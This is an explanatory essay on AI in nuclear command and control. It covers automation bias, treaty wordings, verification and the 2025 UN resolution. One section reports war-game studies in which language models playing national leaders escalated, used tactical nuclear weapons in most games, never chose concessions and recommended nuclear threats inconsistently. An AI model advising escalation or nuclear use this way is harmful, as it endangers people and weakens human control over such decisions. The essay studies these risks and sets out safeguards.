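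A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a serious problem for nuclear warning, where a system might work correctly for years before its first serious false alarm.

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Officers would therefore need to learn when to distrust AI, not just that it can be wrong, and they would get little practice with a system that rarely fails.

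Neither the public nor the cadets had to judge a nuclear warning, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Real officers would probably take more care, but would also be under far more stress. The experiments make it plausible that AI would weaken a leader's scepticism, but they can't show whether his reliability would fall at all, let alone from 99.9% to 99%.

### Language models in simulated crises

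Automation bias would be more dangerous if the advice favoured escalation. Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would do.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a war game in which language models ran invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a predictable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

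*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported much higher rates. Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the program sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more extreme one and told only that player.

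At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. These are meant for use against military forces in the disputed area, unlike strategic weapons, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland. The rates for individual models were lower because the 95% includes games in which only one side used them.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
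|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full-scale war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases the accident rule turned a less extreme action into full-scale war. Some of the tactical uses may also have been accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

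In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. When the scenario had a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. He acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The game's rules probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but a model could still win by using nuclear weapons, and no voters or allies would punish it. Some scenarios told the attacker that "this opportunity may not come again", and that line appeared in Claude's output as a reason to press its advantage. A human player who wanted to win might have acted similarly.

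*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and could choose no escalation, conventional threats or force, or nuclear threats or force. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

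Part of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 choices. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. That is still far below 95%, so the different models, scenarios and rules must also have mattered. Quoting either figure as the rate at which AI "would use" nuclear weapons would be misleading.

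The models in the larger study were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the answers in random order. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and get opposite advice about a nuclear threat. But a consistent model is not necessarily safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent in these scenarios and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

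Changing the wording made less difference than changing the country. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models made significantly more nuclear choices, by up to 8.3 percentage points. Across all the models, nuclear choices averaged 10% when the country was the United States and 31% when it was North Korea. Real differences in nuclear policy may explain some of that gap. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent, which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English.

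Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so neither shows that AI is more aggressive than a human leader. Jensen and colleagues cite a war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments that began in 2019, found no general human approach to using nuclear weapons. It warns against assuming that leaders would avoid using them in a deep crisis.

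A launch-only rule depends on a human decision-maker, but Payne's war games also did not test how people respond to a model's advice, as Computer Weekly noted. A president might ignore a recommendation to attack, or might never see it because a staff officer had rejected it. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. To test that, researchers would have to give experienced decision-makers realistic AI advice and compare their choices with those of a similar group without it.

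A military would probably also use a model with its own instructions, documents and safeguards. Jensen and colleagues say that such a system could behave differently and would need its own tests. Newer models have also replaced those in Payne's study. The war games are a good reason not to put an untested language model near nuclear decisions, but we can't use them to predict what a carefully designed one would recommend.

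### What a launch-only rule leaves out

A launch-only rule covers the use of nuclear weapons, which the models in the larger study rarely recommended. It does not cover nuclear threats, which they recommended much more often, or decisions to put bombers on alert or attack an enemy's radars. Any of these actions could make the other side more likely to believe its own false alarm.

On ChinaTalk, the host Jordan Schneider argued that if a president has five minutes to choose a nuclear response, the situation is already terrible whoever decides. He suggested that AI might do the most good earlier, by preventing a crisis from getting that far. But if AI can do good at that stage, bad AI advice can also do harm there, so it is a mistake to judge the technology only by who gives the launch order.

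A full ban would remove AI's influence on the earlier steps if it also covered the intelligence reports and conventional operations that feed into them. But it would not make leaders good judges of an alarm. Paul (2026) warns in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* that people rely on mental shortcuts that become especially dangerous in a crisis, citing misperceptions during the Cuban missile crisis. Older software can also give false alarms, as it did in 1983.

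Militaries can make the human decision more meaningful without banning AI everywhere. Besides checking the original sensor readings, officers could record their own judgement before seeing the software's. That would preserve a second opinion, but it would not be enough alone, because the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also answered first and still often deferred to the advice they then received. Exercises could also include convincing but wrong advice, since Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people stay more alert when they have seen a system fail.

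A narrower ban, covering only AI that assesses attacks or recommends nuclear strikes, would also help protect a leader's independence. But neither it nor the other measures would give him more time to decide, which depends mainly on whether he believes his forces could survive an attack and retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is of this, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. That confidence would also make it easier for a leader to wait out a doubtful alarm, whatever the software recommended.

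## Can a ban be defined and verified?

A government that wants a treaty on AI in nuclear command has to put into words what the treaty would forbid. It then has to work out how it would know whether other governments were complying. Politicians and diplomats have so far offered five main wordings:

- The full ban, which a House of Lords committee asked the British government to pursue, would prohibit any AI in NC3.
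- The UN control demand comes from the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over all NC3 systems, including those with AI.
- The UN autonomy clause comes from the same resolution. The Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".
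- The three-power formula, from the 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France, promises "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.
- The US–China formula, which Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, is to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

### Six imagined systems

The differences are easiest to see by applying each wording to the same systems. Imagine a nuclear-armed country with the following six:

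- A neural network classifies heat signatures from satellites and raises alerts, which officers review.
- A language model in the command centre condenses a thousand pages of intelligence into one page for the president.
- A planning program proposes strike options and ranks them.
- A learned routing program picks the path a launch order takes, faster than an operator could follow.
- An automated retaliation system, once the president has switched it on, uses a neural network to judge whether an attack has destroyed the leadership. If so, it launches.
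- An intelligence agency outside NC3 runs software that searches satellite images for enemy missile launchers and sends the results to the warning centre.

| System | Full ban | UN control demand | UN autonomy clause | Three-power formula | US–China formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning classifier | Banned: it is AI inside NC3 | Allowed if officers review its alerts | Allowed: it reports an attack but decides nothing | Allowed if a person takes part, since warnings inform the decision | Allowed: it works before the decision |
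| Language model for intelligence | Banned: NC3 includes informing leaders | Allowed if staff oversee it | Allowed: the president decides | Allowed; needs a person if the summary is "critical" | Allowed: it works before the decision |
| Strike-option planner | Banned: it advises leaders inside NC3 | Allowed if planners can change its list | Allowed: it only recommends | Allowed if a person takes part, since the options inform the decision | Allowed: the president chooses |
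| Message routing | Banned: it helps carry the order | Unclear: operators could stop it but not follow each choice | Allowed: the president has already decided | Unclear: sending the order is "executing", but picking a route may not be "critical" | Allowed: the president has already decided |
| Automated retaliation | Banned, if the software counts as AI | Banned, unless switching it on counts as control | Banned, unless switching it on counts as initiating the decision | Banned: nobody takes part in confirming the attack or sending the order | Banned, unless an advance order counts as control |
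| Surveillance AI outside NC3 | Allowed: it is outside NC3 | Allowed: it is outside NC3 | Allowed: it is outside NC3 | Allowed; needs a person if its findings are "critical" | Allowed: it works before the decision |

Only the full ban would remove the classifier, the language model and the planner, the three systems inside NC3 most likely to mislead a president. The UN control demand and the three-power formula would allow all three systems but require people to supervise or take part, without specifying how much those people must do.

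All five wordings, read naturally, would forbid automated retaliation, but a determined government could still argue that most of them allow it. It could use Lowther and McGiffin's defence of their proposed American dead hand, that the software decides nothing because the president has already decided. That argument is weakest against the three-power formula, because someone would still have to take part in carrying out the president's decision.

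The three-power formula is also the only one that might cover the surveillance software, because it applies to any step critical to the decision, whichever network the software runs on. But the formula doesn't define "critical", so an intelligence agency could conclude that its satellite images were not critical.

The UN autonomy clause is unclear about what it forbids and which states it covers. An alarm that automatically summons the president to an emergency conference could be said to "initiate" a decision, so the clause could be read as forbidding automatic alerts, which the Assembly probably didn't intend. The Assembly also addressed the clause to "nuclear-weapon States". If that term has its NPT meaning, the clause leaves out the other four nuclear-armed states.

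### What counts as AI, and what counts as NC3

The full ban and the UN autonomy clause apply only to AI, and specialists disagree about what counts as AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published the work of Su and colleagues, uses the term for any computing technique for solving complex problems that once required human thought. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) uses a narrower definition for nuclear command, which includes only systems trained on large datasets and excludes those that follow pre-programmed rules.

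SIPRI's definition would extend the full ban to existing warning software. Under the narrower definition, a government could build a new system like Perimeter as long as its engineers wrote the launch conditions by hand, which would be a strange thing for the strictest of the five proposals to allow.

Some software would be hard to classify under the narrower definition. Suppose engineers train a neural network on satellite data and find the heat level at which it starts to report a missile. They write that number into a rule-based program and delete the network. The finished program contains nothing that learned from data, but its most important number came from machine learning.

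The other three wordings avoid this problem. The UN control demand covers every NC3 system, with or without AI, and the three-power and US–China formulas don't mention AI. A rule that no machine may order a launch applies equally to a neural network, a program that follows fixed rules and a simple timer.

Governments also mean different things by NC3. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. In China the term refers mainly to software for the technical systems of command and control. If a treaty banned AI in NC3 without listing the systems covered, China could remove AI from its command software, keep it in its early-warning radars and believe it had complied.

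The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) addressed part of this problem in December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that they warned about new technologies in "early warning systems" as well as in command, control and communications, and called on nuclear states to ensure human control. Naming early warning separately makes it harder to claim that the rule doesn't cover radars and satellites. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

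### Russia's objection to undefined terms

The Arms Control Association reports that in the same comments to the UN in which Russia objected to "meaningful human control", it also opposed using "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "forms and degree of human involvement" in international agreements. It also opposed a group of technical standards, including reliability and explainability. Each time, its reason was that international law does not clearly define the terms. Russia did not reject human control itself, and it suggested several ways of exercising it.

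Leaving "meaningful human control" undefined would create a practical problem as well as a legal one. Suppose Russia and the United States signed a treaty requiring such control over launch decisions. One might think an officer who checked a warning for thirty seconds had exercised it, while the other might insist on two officers and a second sensor. Each could accuse the other of a breach, and nothing in the treaty would show which was right.

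Other governments also avoid fixed terms. Su and colleagues note that for conventional weapons the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "control", and that Britain says the human role will vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Officials from some non-nuclear states said in private that a promise of human control might make it seem legitimate for a human to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, doubts like these led the United States to drop the nuclear sentence from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

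One reply to Russia is that treaties often leave important terms undefined. The NPT, for example, restricts the transfer of nuclear weapons without defining them. This reply is only partly convincing, because governments can recognize a nuclear weapon without a definition, whereas "meaningful" is a matter of degree.

A better reply is to replace the adjective with a list of things a person must be able to do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Diplomats have already done some of this work in talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report in which states think a human operator should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and should be able to limit its tasks and targets, change its mission and switch it off.

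A nuclear version might have three conditions. The national leader would have to approve any launch after the alert began. Officers who doubted a warning would need access to the original sensor readings. And no software could send a launch order without a code that only a person held. A lawyer could tell from a description of the procedure whether it met these conditions, without deciding what "meaningful" meant.

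Such precision would create new disagreements, however. American presidents once gave commanders advance authority to launch if the president died, and the condition requiring the leader's approval would also forbid this. A government that relied on such an arrangement would have a strong reason to prefer vague wording.

States have begun discussing military AI at the UN but are far from agreeing on definitions. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarised their written views "without prejudice to their individual positions". Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the June 2026 talks in Geneva as the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices, and they were only an "informal exchange".

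Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia also thought it premature for the General Assembly to take up AI in NC3 before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it. Better definitions would not answer that objection. If Russia won't accept undefined terms and won't let most of the world help define them, work on definitions can begin only when the five nuclear-weapon states choose to start.

Some analysts suspect that Russia wants to keep its options open, and remarks by General Sergei Karakaev, the head of its missile forces, give this some support. In a December 2024 interview quoted by Su and colleagues, he said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because nobody had fully studied the technology, and that such powerful weapons needed constant human attention. But "currently" suggests that his view might change as the technology improves.

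### Narrower bans

Most published proposals for a treaty cover less than the full ban. *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (Greene, 2023) proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states lead talks on banning autonomous and semi-autonomous nuclear weapons that use AI. The most extreme of these weapons would identify its own targets and fire without human approval, while a slightly less extreme version would fire by itself after a person had picked the target. The United States, Russia and China would talk first, then bring in Britain and France, and the final agreement would be among the nuclear-armed states.

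Greene thinks national promises last only as long as the circumstances that produced them. He imagines a world in 2050 in which Russia and China have deployed autonomous missiles, and the United States, trying to keep up, abandons its promise to keep a human in the loop. In the same scenario, North Korea fears the assassination of its leader and deploys missiles that can fire if they sense the shock wave of an attack. Greene knew of no country that had either of the systems he wanted to ban, so countries would give up relatively little by agreeing to a treaty now.

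However, Greene would also ban research and development, which would be very hard to enforce. Engineers can use ordinary computers to train software to recognise targets, and much of that work would be the same for a conventional missile. Leaving research and development out of the ban would matter less than it might seem, because an untested program on a laboratory computer can't launch anything.

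Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They mention Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that governments couldn't evade it by calling a nuclear drone conventional. This broader coverage would make the ban much less attractive to militaries that want autonomous conventional drones.

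In 2023 members of the US Congress proposed a law that would forbid spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. American auditors could check compliance by tracking the spending, without foreign inspectors, but the law would bind only the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* similarly identifies automated retaliation as a use of AI to avoid.

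These proposals are easier to define than the full ban because they concern machines that fire or carry weapons. But they would not cover the software that advises a president. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) criticizes existing initiatives mainly because none adequately covers AI decision support. A War on the Rocks article likewise argued that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons would do little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch.

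Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept blanket bans on technology that might give them an advantage. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, modelled on the agreements of 1972 and 1989 in which the United States and the Soviet Union set procedures for dangerous encounters between their forces. A new agreement might, for example, keep AI-guided underwater drones away from missile submarines. The submarine's owner could sometimes detect a violation with its own sensors, but it could not detect banned software in another state's bunker that way.

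### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

New START, the expired American–Russian treaty, limited things that people could count. Satellites could see missile silos and bomber bases, the two governments exchanged data on their weapons, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year to check the other's data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons.

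Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to verification. To confirm that an American warning program contained no neural network, a Russian inspector would have to learn what makes the program report a missile. No government in either country would let the other learn this.

Software is also easy to copy. A trained model can fit on a portable drive, so a government could delete it before inspectors arrived and restore it after they left. A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a partial solution. Engineers calculate it from the entire contents of a file, and changing even one character produces a completely different fingerprint. Inspectors who had recorded the fingerprint of an approved program could check on later visits that the file was the same without reading it.

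But someone both sides trusted would first have to examine the program and confirm that it contained no AI. And a matching fingerprint would show only that the file had not changed. Inspectors would still need to know that the computer was running that file in daily use, and that no computer in another bunker was running a different one.

Updates would make even this limited check difficult. Engineers often have to change software to fix security flaws, and every change alters the fingerprint. If inspectors had to approve each fix first, hackers could exploit the flaw until they did. Without that approval, engineers could add a neural network in a routine update.

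Inspectors who find dual-use software might still not know whether it breaks the rules. If they found a language model in a command bunker, their hosts might say the staff used it to translate manuals. That could be true during the inspection but stop being true in a crisis, with no change to the software. Compliance with a treaty that allowed AI for maintenance but not for advice would therefore depend on how people used the software, which inspectors can't learn by examining it.

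Some human safeguards are physical and easier to check. Inspectors could watch two officers turn their launch keys. They could also trace cables to check for the physical separation Kimball proposes, in which a warning computer has no connection to the launch equipment. But inspectors would see only the equipment their hosts chose to show them, and they might never see a system like Perimeter, which could bypass the missile crews. Blair learned about Perimeter from insiders.

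### What governments could still check

Inspectors probably couldn't prove that a network contained no AI, but governments could look for other signs that a country was controlling it responsibly. In its resolution, the UN General Assembly called for confidence-building measures, which could provide some of these signs.

The simplest measure is to publish doctrine. The Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states to put human control into practice as well as affirm it, and to tell relevant forums how they do so, as far as national security allows. India has said publicly that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use and that an executive council advises it. A government could also list the steps at which it permits AI, without revealing how any program works. If the list were false, many officers and engineers would know, and one of them might disclose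 it.

Testing standards would be more informative. Su and colleagues recommend special standards for AI in nuclear systems, with regular reviews. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on riskier uses. A government could publish the tests its software must pass and keep the software secret. One test could require every warning classifier to reject simulated versions of the sunlight reflections that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983.

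Passing tests can show only so much. Suppose that engineers want to be 95% confident that a classifier raises a false alarm in fewer than one check in a million. They would need about 3 million independent checks without a false alarm. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of getting through that many checks without an error would be:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

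A satellite that made a check every ten seconds would collect 3 million readings in about a year. But nearly all of them would come from ordinary days, and consecutive readings are too similar to count as independent. The readings would therefore provide little evidence of how the classifier performs in a crisis, when an enemy might be jamming the sensors. The classifier is also only one part of NC3, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole system during a real crisis.

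Governments could also exchange information in private. In his editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball proposed that military officials regularly report which AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks, with independent audits of their practices. Foreign auditors would face the same secrecy as weapons inspectors. Auditors from the country's own parliament could see more if they had security clearance, but other governments would then have to trust them.

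Private exchanges could be useful without audits, since nuclear-armed states have some reason to want one another's weapons to be safe. Su and colleagues compare these exchanges with earlier cooperation on permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. A government that had found a way to stop its warning software from mistaking clouds for missiles could make itself safer by sharing the method with an enemy.

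Notices of failures would build on an existing agreement from 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could cover cases in which AI produced a false alarm or someone had tampered with its data. Governments would be tempted to hide embarrassing faults, but they would have more reason to be honest if the other side had already seen bombers starting their engines and wanted an explanation.

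Joint exercises would let officers see how their counterparts respond to a doubtful alarm. American and Chinese officers could work through an invented crisis in which one country's AI tool wrongly reports a launch. They would learn how quickly the other side used the hotline and whether anyone asked to see the original readings. But both sides would act more carefully than usual and avoid revealing their real procedures, so the exercises would be better for building working relationships than for catching a government that is violating the ban.

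### Whether an unverifiable ban is worth having

The usual objection to a ban that nobody can verify is that only honest governments would obey it. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly continued its biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. If AI greatly improved missile warning, a government that obeyed a full ban could have a worse warning system than a rival that cheated.

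How serious this is depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. In simple terms, cheating is worthwhile if the benefit is greater than the harm from being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is only 5%, the harm has to be more than 20 times the benefit to make cheating not worthwhile. Inspections help by raising the chance of being caught, but a ban can also survive without them if cheating brings little benefit.

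A country with missile submarines that could survive a first strike would gain little from automating retaliation. A government that used such a system as a threat would also reveal that it had broken the ban. But an unverifiable ban might not stop a leader who wants a secret guarantee of retaliation after a surprise attack, as the Soviet leaders did with Perimeter.

A missile-warning classifier, by contrast, could be useful even if kept secret, and outsiders would have little chance of finding it. Governments that believed it was useful would have a strong reason to cheat on a ban, and each would expect the others to cheat too.

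A ban could still influence governments that take their legal duties seriously. Military lawyers could tell a commander that a proposed system was illegal, and companies that write software for armed forces could refuse to work on it. An engineer who discovered a secret programme could cite a clear rule when reporting it. A future leader who wanted to automate launches openly would first have to withdraw from the treaty, which would warn other countries.

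But an unverifiable ban could also do harm. A government accused of hiding a neural network in its warning system couldn't prove its innocence without revealing secrets that would help an attacker. In a crisis, a false accusation could make an enemy more afraid of a sudden launch. The ban could also create misplaced trust. A president who believed Russia had no AI in its warning system might ignore the possibility that a strange Russian alert was a software fault.

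Most nuclear-armed states would probably want to obey a ban on automated launch even if a rival was cheating. An American system that could fire by itself would not protect the United States from a Russian one, and it would add a second way for a war to start by accident. Such a ban is therefore worth having even without inspections.

The answer is less clear for AI in missile warning. If AI made false alarms less likely, governments that obeyed a full ban would give up that benefit, and few would comply without proof that their rivals were complying too.

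## Mexico's resolution at the United Nations

Mexico has no nuclear weapons, but it can lead by asking other governments to agree on a rule. In 2025 it drafted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and on 1 December the UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Klare (2025) called the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3, in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

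### How Mexico won a majority

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. In mid-October it submitted a draft resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six countries had already joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States had tested them in what is now Kiribati.

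The UN General Assembly lists ten additional sponsors, seven of them from Latin America and the Caribbean, where Mexico led the creation of a nuclear-free zone in the 1960s. None of the sixteen sponsors belongs to NATO, though Kazakhstan is in a military alliance with Russia.

Mexico designed the resolution to be easy to support. Its delegate told the First Committee on 30 October that the resolution would not affect the UN budget or create any new mechanism or process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). This assurance was useful because the UN was short of cash.

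In the preamble, the drafters also quoted the sentence that the United States and China affirmed in 2024, and the French and British commitment to human control over critical steps. A government might find it awkward to vote against a text that repeated its own promise. The United States, France and Britain voted against it anyway, and China abstained.

Mexico weakened its draft during the consultations. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland said it voted in favour partly because Mexico had made the text more focused and balanced. Japan also praised the revisions but abstained.

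Mexico's moderate approach seems to have reduced opposition without adding much support. On the day it voted on Mexico's resolution, the Assembly also adopted one in support of the TPNW by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. That far more radical text won one more vote than Mexico's but had five times as many opponents. At least 36 of the states that voted against it, including Japan, did not vote against Mexico's.

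### What the four paragraphs ask for

Resolution 80/23 has a preamble, which gives the reasons for the resolution, and four operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants done.

In paragraph 1 the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". "Demands" is strong language, but the Assembly can't enforce the demand. With this wording, the Assembly also accepted that some NC3 systems will contain AI.

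The Assembly did not define control or oversight, and supporters already describe the demand differently. Iran's delegate said the resolution underscored the need for "meaningful human control", while Zimbabwe's called it a demand for "total and uncompromised human control", but neither phrase is in the resolution's text. Switzerland complained that Mexico had not addressed what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons.

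In paragraph 2, the Assembly urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that people will control and oversee any NC3 system that uses AI, and that no such system will "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition, but the Assembly only asked governments to make the promise themselves.

The request applies to states "that have not yet done so", so the United States, Britain and France could claim that they already had. The Assembly also wanted governments to put the promise into practice. That is harder for the three to claim, because they have published little about how they do it. The Assembly asked governments to describe their measures to "relevant forums", but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so each government can decide how much to reveal.

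**Further talks.** In paragraph 3 the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures, but did not say who should develop them or by when. It mentioned meetings of treaty members, regional forums and the "disarmament machinery", a UN term for bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. All nine nuclear-armed states belong to that conference, which decides by consensus, so any of them can block negotiations. During the same First Committee session, France's delegate complained that two states had for decades been blocking talks there on material for nuclear bombs.

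In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in 2026. This is the only paragraph that did not depend on the nuclear powers' cooperation.

The Assembly did not ban any technology or start negotiations on a treaty that would. Klare wrote that the resolution calls on the nuclear-armed states to take "immediate steps", but the Assembly set no deadline.

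The first three paragraphs all contain the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The phrase addresses some non-nuclear states' concern that promising human control could make nuclear use seem legitimate if a human ordered it. Zimbabwe's delegate likewise said that his government did not support the resolution as a licence for any use or threat of nuclear weapons.

### How states voted

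The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025) records the result, and the General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) confirms the meeting's date. Klare gives the date as 6 November. That was the last day the Committee took decisions, according to the General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), which may explain the mistake.

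The Committee sometimes adopts texts without a vote, but the United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on this draft or parts of it, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

States voted separately on two paragraphs. One, in the preamble, warned that AI could malfunction, suffer intrusions or produce "hallucinations", with catastrophic results. The Committee kept it by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. Switzerland abstained because it thought the paragraph confused general computer risks with those specific to AI and might overstate the chance of an AI error directly causing a nuclear incident.

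The other paragraph put the subject on the 2026 agenda. The Committee voted 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to keep the paragraph. In the full Assembly a month later, eight states voted against it, opposing even further discussion of the subject.

Nobody forced a separate vote on the demand for human control. Such a vote would have been uncomfortable for the United States, Britain and France, because they would have had to either endorse the Assembly's demand or vote against a principle they claim to follow.

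The table shows how the nine nuclear-armed states voted in the Assembly and the main reasons they gave.

| State | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Neither is on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes |
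| China | Abstained | The text overemphasised the risks and touched on sensitive systems |
| India | Abstained | The concepts need more discussion, and AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text was too narrow and overlooked differences in what states disclose |

The other three opponents, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, have no nuclear weapons. Argentina also voted with the United States and Israel that day against two resolutions on nuclear weapons in the Middle East, so its vote on Mexico's resolution may have had more to do with its general foreign policy than with AI.

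Most American allies did not join the United States in voting against the resolution. Britain and France were the only other NATO members to vote against it, and Australia and South Korea did not vote against it either. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained. New Zealand, which has close defence ties with the United States but does not rely on its nuclear weapons, voted in favour.

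### Why the Western powers voted no

France's delegate explained the vote on behalf of all three Western powers. She said they could not support a text that did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. She then repeated their 2022 promise of human control.

Their complaint about the text is fair. In the preamble, the Assembly mentioned that AI could help verify disarmament and said that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should help reduce risks. It did not mention more reliable warning or better protection against hackers. Switzerland also thought Mexico could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

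But this is a weak reason to vote no. Japan and India raised similar concerns and abstained, and Switzerland voted in favour. The resolution would not have denied the three governments any of the benefits they had in mind, because it allows AI anywhere in NC3 under human control.

They may have had other reasons. Mennesson and Harjani, of the Singapore research school RSIS, think the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the new expectations about their behaviour that even a non-binding resolution can create. The resolution also covers whole NC3 systems, while the three Western governments promised human control only over "critical" actions and left themselves to decide which those are. A government that wanted to keep this freedom would have reason to oppose the resolution, though none of the three said so.

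The United States raised a further objection to UN action on AI in response to a different resolution, which concerned military AI in general and arranged for states to meet in Geneva in 2026. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one in 2025, when its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare considers the American vote against Mexico's resolution consistent with this view.

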